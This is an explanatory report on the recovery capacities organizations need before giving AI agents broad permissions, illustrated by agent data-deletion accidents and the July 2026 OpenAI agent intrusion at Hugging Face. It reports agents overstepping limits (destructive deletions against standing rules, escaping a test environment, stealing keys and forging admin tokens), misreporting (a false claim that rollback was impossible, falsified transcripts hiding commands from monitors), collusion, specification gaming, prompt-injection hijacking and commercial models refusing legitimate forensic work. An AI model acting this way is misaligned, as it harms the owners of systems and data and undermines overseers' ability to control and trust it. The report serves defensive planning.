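# Infrastructure preconditions for giving AI agents broad permissions

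## What broad permissions are and why recovery matters

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of individual steps. Organizations use agents to write software, run cloud servers and manage data. Some give an agent broad permissions, meaning authority to change or delete live systems, data, backups or accounts without a person approving each action. Whether an organization is ready to grant that authority depends partly on how quickly it could restore what the agent changed or deleted.

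Suppose a company sells ferry tickets online. It rents servers and databases from a cloud provider and has an agent install updates, restart servers that hang, and remove unused storage. The engineer who set up the agent gave it an existing administrator account because narrower accounts kept producing error messages. That account can delete any of the company's fourteen databases. For months this makes no difference. Then, while clearing out unused storage, the agent deletes a database named "tickets-old", which holds the current bookings despite its name.

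### How an agent acts, and what makes a permission broad

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools. The two work in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model produces text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a deletion command and a database identifier. The software sends the request to the cloud provider with a credential, which is a password, key, token or certificate that a system accepts as proof of identity or authority. The provider's system checks the credential, runs the command and returns a result, and the model continues from that result.

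That check covers only whether the credential permits the deletion, not whether anyone at the ferry company wanted it. When an agent deleted a customer's database at the hosting company Railway in April 2026, Railway treated the request like one from an ordinary deployment script, as Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Railway's tokens show how much the reach of a credential can vary. An account token gives access to everything the user has in every workspace. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers a single project, or only one environment within it, such as the one for testing. Breadth also depends on what a token allows and how long it lasts. A token that can only read logs is narrower than one that can delete disks in the same project, and a token that expires in an hour is narrower than one that works for years.

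People often grant broad permissions for convenience. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 guide by six government security agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can access everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asks. Agents can also widen their own authority. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the AI developer's model, Claude, was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account, but an automated check stopped it.

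The damage an account can do also depends on which part of a system it can reach. *Control planes and data planes*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes between two parts. The control plane provides the administrative interfaces for creating, describing, updating, deleting and listing resources, while the data plane does a service's everyday work, such as reading from and writing to a disk. Cloud consoles, deployment pipelines and identity services all belong to the control plane. An agent confined to the ferry company's data plane could still overwrite bookings, but one with control-plane authority could use a handful of commands to remove the database, the server and the accounts of the people who would repair them.

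### Three ways it goes wrong

The ferry agent misread a name while doing its assigned job, and nobody had tampered with it. Abdelwahab argues that agents work from an interpretation of a task, that the interpretation can drift, and that they have no real sense of blast radius, meaning everything that one compromised or mistaken identity could damage. Abdelwahab adds that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and sometimes make it worse. Abdelwahab writes for the company whose interface ran the April deletion and so has an interest in stressing the agent's failings, but a misleading label is enough to explain the ferry case.

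An outsider can also take control of an agent. In what NIST calls agent hijacking, an attacker places malicious instructions in data that the agent may read. For example, while tracing a fault for the ferry company, the agent might read a passenger's complaint that tells it to export the customer list. This can work because the model receives both its instructions and its data as text, with no dependable boundary between them. An attacker who copies the agent's key can use it directly. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that keys are easiest to steal when organizations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly, and that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity look legitimate in the logs. Control can also come through a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that someone deliberately planted in the model.

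Lastly, an agent may pursue its goal by means nobody approved. If the ferry agent were told to cut the storage bill by a fifth, it could meet the target by deleting the backups. Engineers call this specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report of a small case in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not undo. This failure is harder to catch than an error because the agent completes its task, so a check for completion would not detect it.

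### Preventing, limiting and reversing damage

Some controls prevent a damaging action by denying the account permission or requiring a person to approve the command. Others allow the action but limit the spread of the damage, for example by giving each database its own account or capping deletions per hour. Neither kind reverses the damage, which requires undo periods, backups or rebuilds.

Prevention is the most efficient of these when it works, and official guidance relies on it heavily, even advising organizations never to give agents broad access. But some harmful actions still get through. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they receive, so the prompts seldom stop anything. The figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic itself says.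 Limits on spread can also fail, because somebody has to set the boundaries in advance and the agent may find a credential that lies outside them.

Reversal can work whatever caused the damage, provided that the damage doesn't extend to the means of recovery, but often it does. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a storage volume deletes all of its backups. Methods for undoing an agent's actions are also not yet well established. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the industry how widely it had implemented undos and rollbacks for agents.

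Before an agent receives broad permissions, an organization might have to demonstrate four capacities in a readiness check. These mainly concern limiting and reversing the agent's actions.

A scoped identity is an account that belongs to one agent alone and covers only named resources, actions and times. With such an account, the ferry agent could have removed idle disks but done nothing to databases.

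Mass rotation means replacing all of an organization's credentials, or a large class of them, in one operation. It shuts out anyone who has copied a key, even if nobody has discovered the theft.

In immutable infrastructure, operators never alter a server or container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) in place. They replace it with one built from a new image. The equivalent for data is an immutable backup, which no account, even an administrator's, can alter or delete for a set period.

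A clean rebuild restores service by building new systems from sources known to be untouched, instead of cleaning the old ones. An organization that hasn't rehearsed a rebuild can only guess how long it will take.

| Precondition | The agent errs | An outsider hijacks the agent or steals its key | The agent uses unapproved means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped identity | Limits which systems the mistake can reach | Limits what planted instructions or the stolen key can do | Limits the available means, unless the agent finds another credential |
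| Mass rotation | Hardly helps | Ends the use of stolen keys; does nothing about planted text | Helps if the agent has collected credentials it should not have |
| Immutable infrastructure and backups | Replaces damaged servers; preserves a copy of the data | Removes changes made on servers; preserves a copy of the data | Same, and keeps the backups out of the agent's reach |
| Tested clean rebuild | Needed only when the damage is wide | The main remedy when nobody knows what the intruder altered | Helps when the agent's changes are many or hard to trace |

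Rotating all credentials at once does little against error because the mistaken agent holds a valid credential and would receive the next one too. Scoped identities help in every column, but only while no broader key is accessible. In the April case, the agent used an account-wide token it found on the user's machine.

### Measuring a recovery

Suppose the ferry agent deletes the database at 14:00. Staff notice at 14:37 and have tickets on sale again at 20:00. The recovery time, from losing the service to having it back, is six hours. The company backs up its data every night at 02:00, so the recovery point, the moment to which it can restore the data, is 02:00 that morning. At an average of 50 tickets an hour, the backup is missing 600 sales from the 12 hours before the deletion. The blast radius is all fourteen databases the agent's account could have deleted, even though it deleted only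 one. Staff create the new database through the control plane. If the agent had also deleted their accounts, they would have had to regain access first, and recovery would have taken more than six hours.

If the agent had also deleted the nightly backups, and the latest copy elsewhere was from 02:00 on the 1st, the recovery point would move back thirteen days and the number of missing sales would rise from 600 to 16,200.

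Organizations set targets for both measures. TechTarget's *RPO vs. RTO* defines the recovery time objective as the maximum acceptable downtime and the recovery point objective as the most data an organization can tolerate losing. The glossary entry in NIST's *RPO* defines the recovery point objective as a point in time, which is equivalent. Recovery time is more ambiguous. NIST's definition, as Ohio State University quotes it, covers how long a system's components can be in the recovery phase, so it leaves out the 37 minutes in which nobody at the ferry company knew anything was wrong. A measure of what an agent can do to a business should start at the deletion.

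### Seconds to act, longer to notice

The 37 minutes come from a 2024 survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. That was the median time to detect an outage with high business impact, and 29% of respondents reported an hour or more. An agent that issues one command every ten seconds would issue 222 in that time. The April deletion on Railway took nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and the outage lasted 30 hours. A single command can also have very large effects. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Here too, an automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

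Intrusions can take much longer to notice than outages, because customers complain about outages while intruders avoid attention. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes a year of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Attackers have also become faster. One criminal group often breaks in and hands the access to another, and the median time between the two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Agents can be slow to trace as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an agent system ran many thousands of actions inside the company's AI platform over the second weekend of July 2026. The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not connect them to the incident until July 20, according to the timeline in Willison's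 *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Late discovery can also leave a company without a safe recovery point. If the ferry company keeps each nightly backup for seven days and finds an intruder fourteen days after the break-in, every backup it still has was made after the break-in and may contain the intruder's changes. Kutscher adds that ransomware groups now deliberately target backup systems, identity services and management platforms so that victims cannot recover without paying.

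Staff will therefore seldom interrupt a damaging run halfway. They can shrink the blast radius beforehand and shorten the recovery time afterwards.

### Damage that no rebuild reverses

Anthropic grades harmful agent actions from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible act such as overwriting a scratch file, deleting rows from a live database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. That order makes sense because a company with good backups can usually restore deleted rows, but backups can't retrieve a leaked copy. Leaks can arise from ordinary work. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it. Credentials are a partial exception because rotating a leaked key makes it worthless, though rotation doesn't erase anything the holder has already read.

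Sent messages can't be undone either. If the ferry agent wrongly tells every passenger that the morning sailing is cancelled, some will have booked with a competitor before a correction arrives, even if it takes only minutes. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes research by Anthropic in which only a tiny fraction of agent actions, such as messages to outside recipients, had irreversible consequences. But software engineering dominated the usage in that research, and the share would presumably be higher for an agent that runs a mailbox or a sales desk.

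Payments fall in between. The company may get its money back, but only if the bank or recipient cooperates, regardless of what the company has rebuilt. Similarly, the company's backups don't contain the 600 missing ticket sales, but it may be able to reconstruct them from card records and confirmation emails.

Only prevention and limits on how far damage spreads are of much use against disclosure, messages and payments. A ferry company's ability to rebuild everything in six hours is a good reason to let an agent manage its servers, but it doesn't justify giving the agent access to the customer mailbox or the power to pay invoices.

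## Accidents in which agents deleted data

The best-documented accidents happened during ordinary programming work, and nobody had hijacked the agents or stolen a key. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent working on a test version of a system destroyed the live version, and what the owner permanently lost depended on which copies existed elsewhere. A fifth case, the loss of a television season, may not have involved an agent.

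### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder, Crane, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task, then sent a single delete command. The volume held the production database, which was gone nine seconds later.

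Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules told it not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the order of events, but it is weaker evidence than the confession Crane calls it. A model composes such an explanation after the event and may produce a story that is merely plausible.

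Accounts of the PocketOS deletion disagree about which key the agent used. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) writes that the agent found an AWS key, used it to reach the database and then looked for the backups. Smith drew on an interview with the head of AppViewX, which sells credential management. PocketOS's founder, Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, both say the key was PocketOS's own Railway token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that it gave access to the whole account. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions AWS or a search for backups. One command deleted the volume and its attached backups.

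Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Apart from a login method for third-party apps, Railway's narrower tokens limit where the holder can act but not which operations it can perform. If the domains belonged to the live site, a token limited to the live environment could presumably still have deleted the live volume.

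Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but the agent called an older interface that deleted data immediately. Customers could schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups, according to Railway's *Backups*, but the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment processor was also still billing firms that had signed up in the previous three months, although their accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

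On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Railway says the customer has all its data. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. The delete command had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

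The complete data took about two days to return, although the restoration itself took half an hour. The 30-hour outage that many reports mention is the time that had passed when Crane wrote the post, and by then the rental firms were working again from the old backup. Crane had written to Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. Most of the delay was apparently spent reaching somebody who knew that a usable copy existed and could restore it.

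Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface that the agent used, but a different command might still delete data permanently. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received after a command run inside a live database erased its contents. The person who replied called the two situations very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps snapshots for that kind of loss.

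### Test data and live data

Replit is a platform where people build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted data from the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Replit used the same database for testing and live data and connected the agent directly to it, so the agent didn't have to find a key. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but as at PocketOS, written instructions did not prevent the deletion.

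The account of how the data was deleted comes mainly from the agent's own messages. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* quotes the agent as writing that it had seen empty query results and destroyed the data "in seconds". 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the command it gave, a "push" that makes a database match the structure described in the code. Such commands are meant for development and delete any data that no longer fits that structure, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post by the database-tool company Prisma.

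The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database* dates the rollback to the day after the deletion. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had no good basis for its claim. An owner who had practiced a rollback beforehand would have known whether one was possible without asking the agent.

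SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund and promised to separate development databases from live ones. The agent's sessions now connect to the development database, while the published app uses another. Replit's *Data recovery* also describes how to restore the live database to an earlier point, and one of the paid plans keeps seven days of history.

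A year later, a developer made a similar mix-up possible by manually connecting Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website that compares software tools. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The developer was reworking the site, whose database was hosted on Supabase, and had given the agent permission to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of that structure. To make the comparison, Prisma replays the history of changes in a scratch copy called a "shadow" database. It empties this database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database.

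Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting nearly 130 entries about tools, along with users, reviews and likes. Two tables vanished entirely because Prisma was rebuilding the structure from outdated files that didn't include them. This took about ten minutes. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that the database was gone and that it was at fault. Abdelwahab remarks that agents tend to carry on after a mistake. This one didn't, but its prompt disclosure didn't restore any data. Backups covered part of the loss, and the developer still had to rebuild the site and fill the database again. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which dates the accident to July 28, records that most of the content was eventually recovered or rebuilt.

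Madden blames the tools more than the agents. When a tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often includes the flag that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish a task will use it. In one case on Madden's list, a request to change a single field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed at the live database. Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma without a shadow database or a reset command, but the criticism also applies to older versions of Prisma. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Better tools would have prevented the Supabase accident, but they don't replace a restriction on the account.

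In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files while repairing software that analyzes historical stock-options data. It had to rebuild a testing environment that contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as real folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted those (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). It presumably needed no credential beyond the user's own rights on the machine.

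TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the run deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that earlier versions of the files could not be recovered. Other developers criticized the lack of a remote copy. The story rests on one Reddit post that is no longer online, so the mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed. If the account is right, this was the worst outcome of the four, because the only earlier versions of the files were stored where the same run could delete them.

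### The television season

In October 2026 several outlets reported that an agent had wiped the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, weeks before its premiere on November 22 (e.g., Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The claim came from the newspaper Aftonbladet. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server and that nobody could recover the files.

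TV4, the broadcaster, denies that an AI agent deleted a season of its Swedish reality series, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that TV4 attributes the loss to human error and a failed backup. The loss is undisputed, and the season needs a complete re-edit. The premiere has moved to 2027.

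The original claim is anonymous, and TV4 has denied it on the record. On this evidence, the deletion of the season's edit shouldn't count as an agent accident, though a broadcaster may have reasons to play down such a story. The case is still useful for understanding recovery, because the backup failed and would have failed whoever deleted the edit.

### What 188 cases can show

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if customers worry about such accidents. That doesn't make the cases false, and their number suggests that the accidents at PocketOS and Replit were not isolated. The collection can't show how often an agent with broad permissions will delete something important.

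The accident rate is unknown because nobody has counted the agent sessions in which nothing went wrong. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the 188 cases came from a million sessions, but one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

The numerator is unreliable too, because a collection of public reports contains only accidents that somebody chose to disclose. AppViewX's chief executive told Smith of one case that never made the news, in which an agent asked to create a sample database found a key to a remote server and copied real personal information into a test database that the whole team could see. Successful recoveries are probably underrepresented as well, since a developer who loses everything may post about it, while a company that restores a table from last night's backup has little reason to. The share of permanent losses in such a collection would therefore be a poor guide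 to how often lost data can be recovered.

Public reports also preserve early errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss", although the data was recovered. One of the three reports in the AI Incident Database's entry on the Supabase accident dates it to early August, though Antipov had written about it on July 30. Anyone compiling cases from headlines in mid-October would probably have included the television season.

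Collections like Cyera's are better for studying how accidents happen than for estimating how often they happen. An organization can check whether its own controls would have stopped each accident mechanism without knowing how common that mechanism is.

### Which preconditions would have helped

Rotating all credentials at once does little to prevent mistakes, and three of these agents used access that a user or a platform had deliberately given them. PocketOS is a partial exception, because an expiry date might have made the forgotten token useless before the agent found it. Replacing servers from a clean image would not have brought back the missing data, and the servers themselves were sound.

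An ordinary separate backup would have been enough to restore the data in all four agent cases, except for changes made since the last copy. None of these agents looked for backups, so the copy only had to be out of reach of the command that deleted the original and didn't need to be immutable. PocketOS would have needed a copy outside the Railway account, because the token covered everything in it. Stronger protection matters in other accidents, such as one on Madden's list in which an agent deleted a hosted database and its snapshots.

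| Loss | Scoped identity | Immutable backup | Tested recovery | Plain separate backup enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Prevents it if the token can only change domains | Reverses it | Shortens the two days, because staff know which copies exist and whom to call | Yes, if kept outside the Railway account |
| Replit database | Prevents it if the agent can reach only a development database | Reverses it, as the platform's ordinary rollback did | Shows the owner beforehand that rollback works | Yes |
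| Supabase database | Prevents it if the agent cannot change live tables | Reverses it | Exposes the gaps in the backups | Yes, if complete and recent |
| 48,000 files | Limits the deletion to the test folder | Reverses it | Reveals that no remote copy exists | Yes |
| Television edit (agent's role denied) | Helps only if an agent did it | Reverses it if the backup has actually run | Probably exposes the failed backup | Yes, if it works |

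## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They copied data and credentials, but there is no sign that they deleted anything customers relied on. Hugging Face therefore had to work out which of its servers and keys it could still trust, rather than restore lost data. OpenAI had the same problem, because the agents had also taken over parts of its research infrastructure.

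The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 26 technical report, Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure, and Hugging Face's July 27 timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). All times are in UTC.

| July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | An internal package service fails. Staff find that agents have administrator access to it, revoke the agents' credentials and bring a rebuilt service online | |
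| 7–8 | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet again | |
| 11–13 | Agents steal the rebuilt service's signing key, and nobody notices | Agents move through several clusters until staff cut network access |
| 16–17 | Asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Discloses the intrusion. Has rebuilt compromised nodes and rotated affected credentials, and has begun a wider rotation |
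| 19 | An alert arrives at 12:03, and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | |
| 20 | Removes the agents' accounts, starts a full rebuild and learns that its own agents were the intruders | Confirms that it has already rotated two of the credentials OpenAI found |
| 23–29 | Shuts down the models and locks away their files | Publishes its timeline |

### Two and a half days inside

Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 actions between July 9 and July 13. Many of the early ones took place outside Hugging Face, while the agents were preparing. The company's account, quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. That fits OpenAI's record of the first data leaving a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 12,699 of the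 actions took place in the last three days, or between three and four a minute.

Two and a half days is short compared with the 14-day median that Mandiant reports for intrusions in general, but it was long enough for the agents to gain administrator access to several clusters, which are groups of servers that software manages as one. By OpenAI's count, the agents went from running code in one container to having that access in less than 13 hours.

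Hugging Face credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with catching the intrusion. According to the company's later timeline, several monitoring tools had detected the attack while it was running, but the alerts never reached a high enough severity. Accounts differ on why. According to noze, nothing connected the separate signals, whereas Delinea's *Every credential was a read* describes a system that connected them correctly but failed to escalate the result. The agents did most of their work on a Saturday and Sunday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

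### Rebuilding when in doubt

By July 16, three days after cutting the agents off, Hugging Face had closed the flaws they used, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the credentials it knew they had taken. It had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) made the scale of the work public, drawing on a call with nearly 700 chief information security officers and on the Hugging Face response team's account. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, Hugging Face rotated every credential, tore down the compromised clusters and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images.

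The rebuild took longer than the company expected. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across the network, and this harmless code resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Where responders couldn't tell the two apart, they rebuilt the system. This probably meant replacing some healthy servers, but it spared staff many judgments where one mistake could have left the intruder inside. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) now recommends that others also prefer rebuilding, partly because AI agents leave so much meaningless or invented material that analyzing it all can overwhelm a team.

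Rebuilding a server from an image only helps if the agents haven't altered the image, and they might have, because they had gained write access to Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI reports that one agent changed a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which triggered an automated test run. Nobody merged it. Hugging Face found that its published packages and container images matched their expected digests, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Its review also found no unauthorized changes in the code, presumably because the agent's branch no longer existed. Without those checks, Hugging Face could have reinstalled the agents' changes on a third of its servers.

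### Forensic tools the company could run itself

Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had taken so it could decide which credentials to rotate. It first sent the attack logs to leading AI models through their developers' commercial services. Noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. They refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safety rules did not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

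Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anybody can download), on its own servers. The company says it finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running the model on its own servers also meant that the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

The analysis mattered for credential rotation because the agents had encoded much of what they stole. According to noze, a plain search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding the traffic. Replacing only those would have left the rest working. Replacing every credential is safer because it doesn't depend on a complete list of what was stolen, but a company would still need the analysis to learn what data had leaked.

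SANS, a security training organization, expects this friction in the response to be what security chiefs recognize first in the case. The Cloud Security Alliance advises organizations to choose an open-weight model in advance and test whether it can analyze malicious code. Arranging special access with a commercial developer might also prevent refusals, but the organization would still have to send live credentials to another company during a breach.

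Logs are also less reliable when agents can tamper with them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers at METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the transcript show a different command from the one it ran. The falsified passages were all small. OpenAI reports that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. Neither finding is directly about Hugging Face's logs, but both are relevant to whether an organization should leave a server running without rebuilding it because an agent's own record looks harmless.

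### One credential for every cluster

Late on July 11, the agents stole the credential of a shared connector that Hugging Face used to reach its clusters. Years earlier, somebody had put the connector's service account (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person) in a group with unlimited administrator rights. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". The separation between clusters should have contained the intrusion, but this account gave the agents access to all of them.

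Other credentials were dangerous because they lasted too long. AuthMind, an identity-security vendor, points to an unchanging database password that the agents read at the start and used days later. Fourteen access tokens that Hugging Face users had left in a public dataset were also still valid. If the password and tokens had expired within hours, most would probably have been useless by the time the agents tried them.

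Expiry wouldn't have been enough for every credential, because the agents also copied a signing key, which a service uses to mark its tokens as genuine. With the key, they could keep producing valid tokens even if each one expired quickly. Revoking those tokens wouldn't have stopped them until Hugging Face replaced the key. After an intrusion like this, an organization has to replace its signing keys as well as its passwords and tokens to shut the intruder out.

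Accounts with narrow permissions limited what the agents could do. AuthMind counts 84 refused operations against Hugging Face's credential store, and the cloud provider rejected every change the agents attempted with the role they had captured. OpenAI describes an agent whose temporary credentials for a single server let it read information about that server but not the secrets of the wider cluster. The agents got further by finding a key with broader access, as also happened at PocketOS.

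OpenAI's research systems had the same fault. Willison's summary of the company's conference talk lists service accounts with excessive permissions among the reasons the agents could get from one machine to control of a whole cluster.

### OpenAI's two clean-ups

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a security test in which agents were using a package service, which stores software for installation, as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed.

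The next day responders found that the agents had administrator access. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on July 6, less than five and a half hours after the responders had opened a security incident. They also removed a credential that many agents had shared and blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator access. The tests resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, agents used the rebuilt service to reach the internet again.

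OpenAI quickly rebuilt the affected service, but the agents returned through a separate, previously unknown flaw. A complete rebuild with the same software would probably have been vulnerable to them as well. The repairs did block the old methods. Three early attempts to get out failed, as did attempts on July 9 to regain administrator rights.

OpenAI hadn't dealt with the agents themselves. It reconnected them to the same service before its incident response leads understood that the agents were cooperating. Some ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board existed. That training had rewarded this sort of improvised collaboration, and replacing servers doesn't remove a tendency the model has learned.

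Events later in the month are stronger evidence for thorough rotation. On July 13 the agents stole the rebuilt service's signing key, and OpenAI didn't notice. On July 19 agents running on a different model found the key material and the code for forging tokens in a readable part of the service's storage. They made a new administrator token, which the service accepted. They hadn't needed to keep a hidden program running in the meantime. Regular key rotation could have prevented this if the key had been replaced between the theft and July 19. Even a perfect rotation on July 6 would have come a week too early.

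The second response was also slow to start. The alert came at 12:03 on July 19. According to OpenAI's event table, the agents read 956 secrets from a central store at 14:43, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. By then, OpenAI had hundreds more credentials to replace. Pausing the agents before investigating would have kept that number lower.

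OpenAI went much further this time. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. They reimaged the servers known to be compromised and started a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from the test environment and later removed the package service from it. By July 23 it had shut down the family of models involved and locked away their files, but staff found one more copy running on July 29.

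OpenAI reports no further break-in after this, but that doesn't show the full rebuild was needed, because the company removed the agents at the same time, which might have been enough on its own. It is still fairly clear that a company that suspects its own agent should first stop it, then replace every credential it could have read, and then rebuild whatever it could have changed.

The two companies' investigations connected on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face keys among files the agents had stored with another company and asked Hugging Face to disable them. Hugging Face had already rotated two of the keys. That rotation had worked before OpenAI, the only company able to switch the agents off, knew they needed to be stopped.

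### What the companies changed

Hugging Face tightened the rules on which programs may run in its clusters. It also blocked containers from reaching the internal service that provides a server's cloud credentials, according to noze.

OpenAI's changes focus on containment and detection. It now requires high-risk agent code to run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network restriction. AI monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. The company is also building a tool that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

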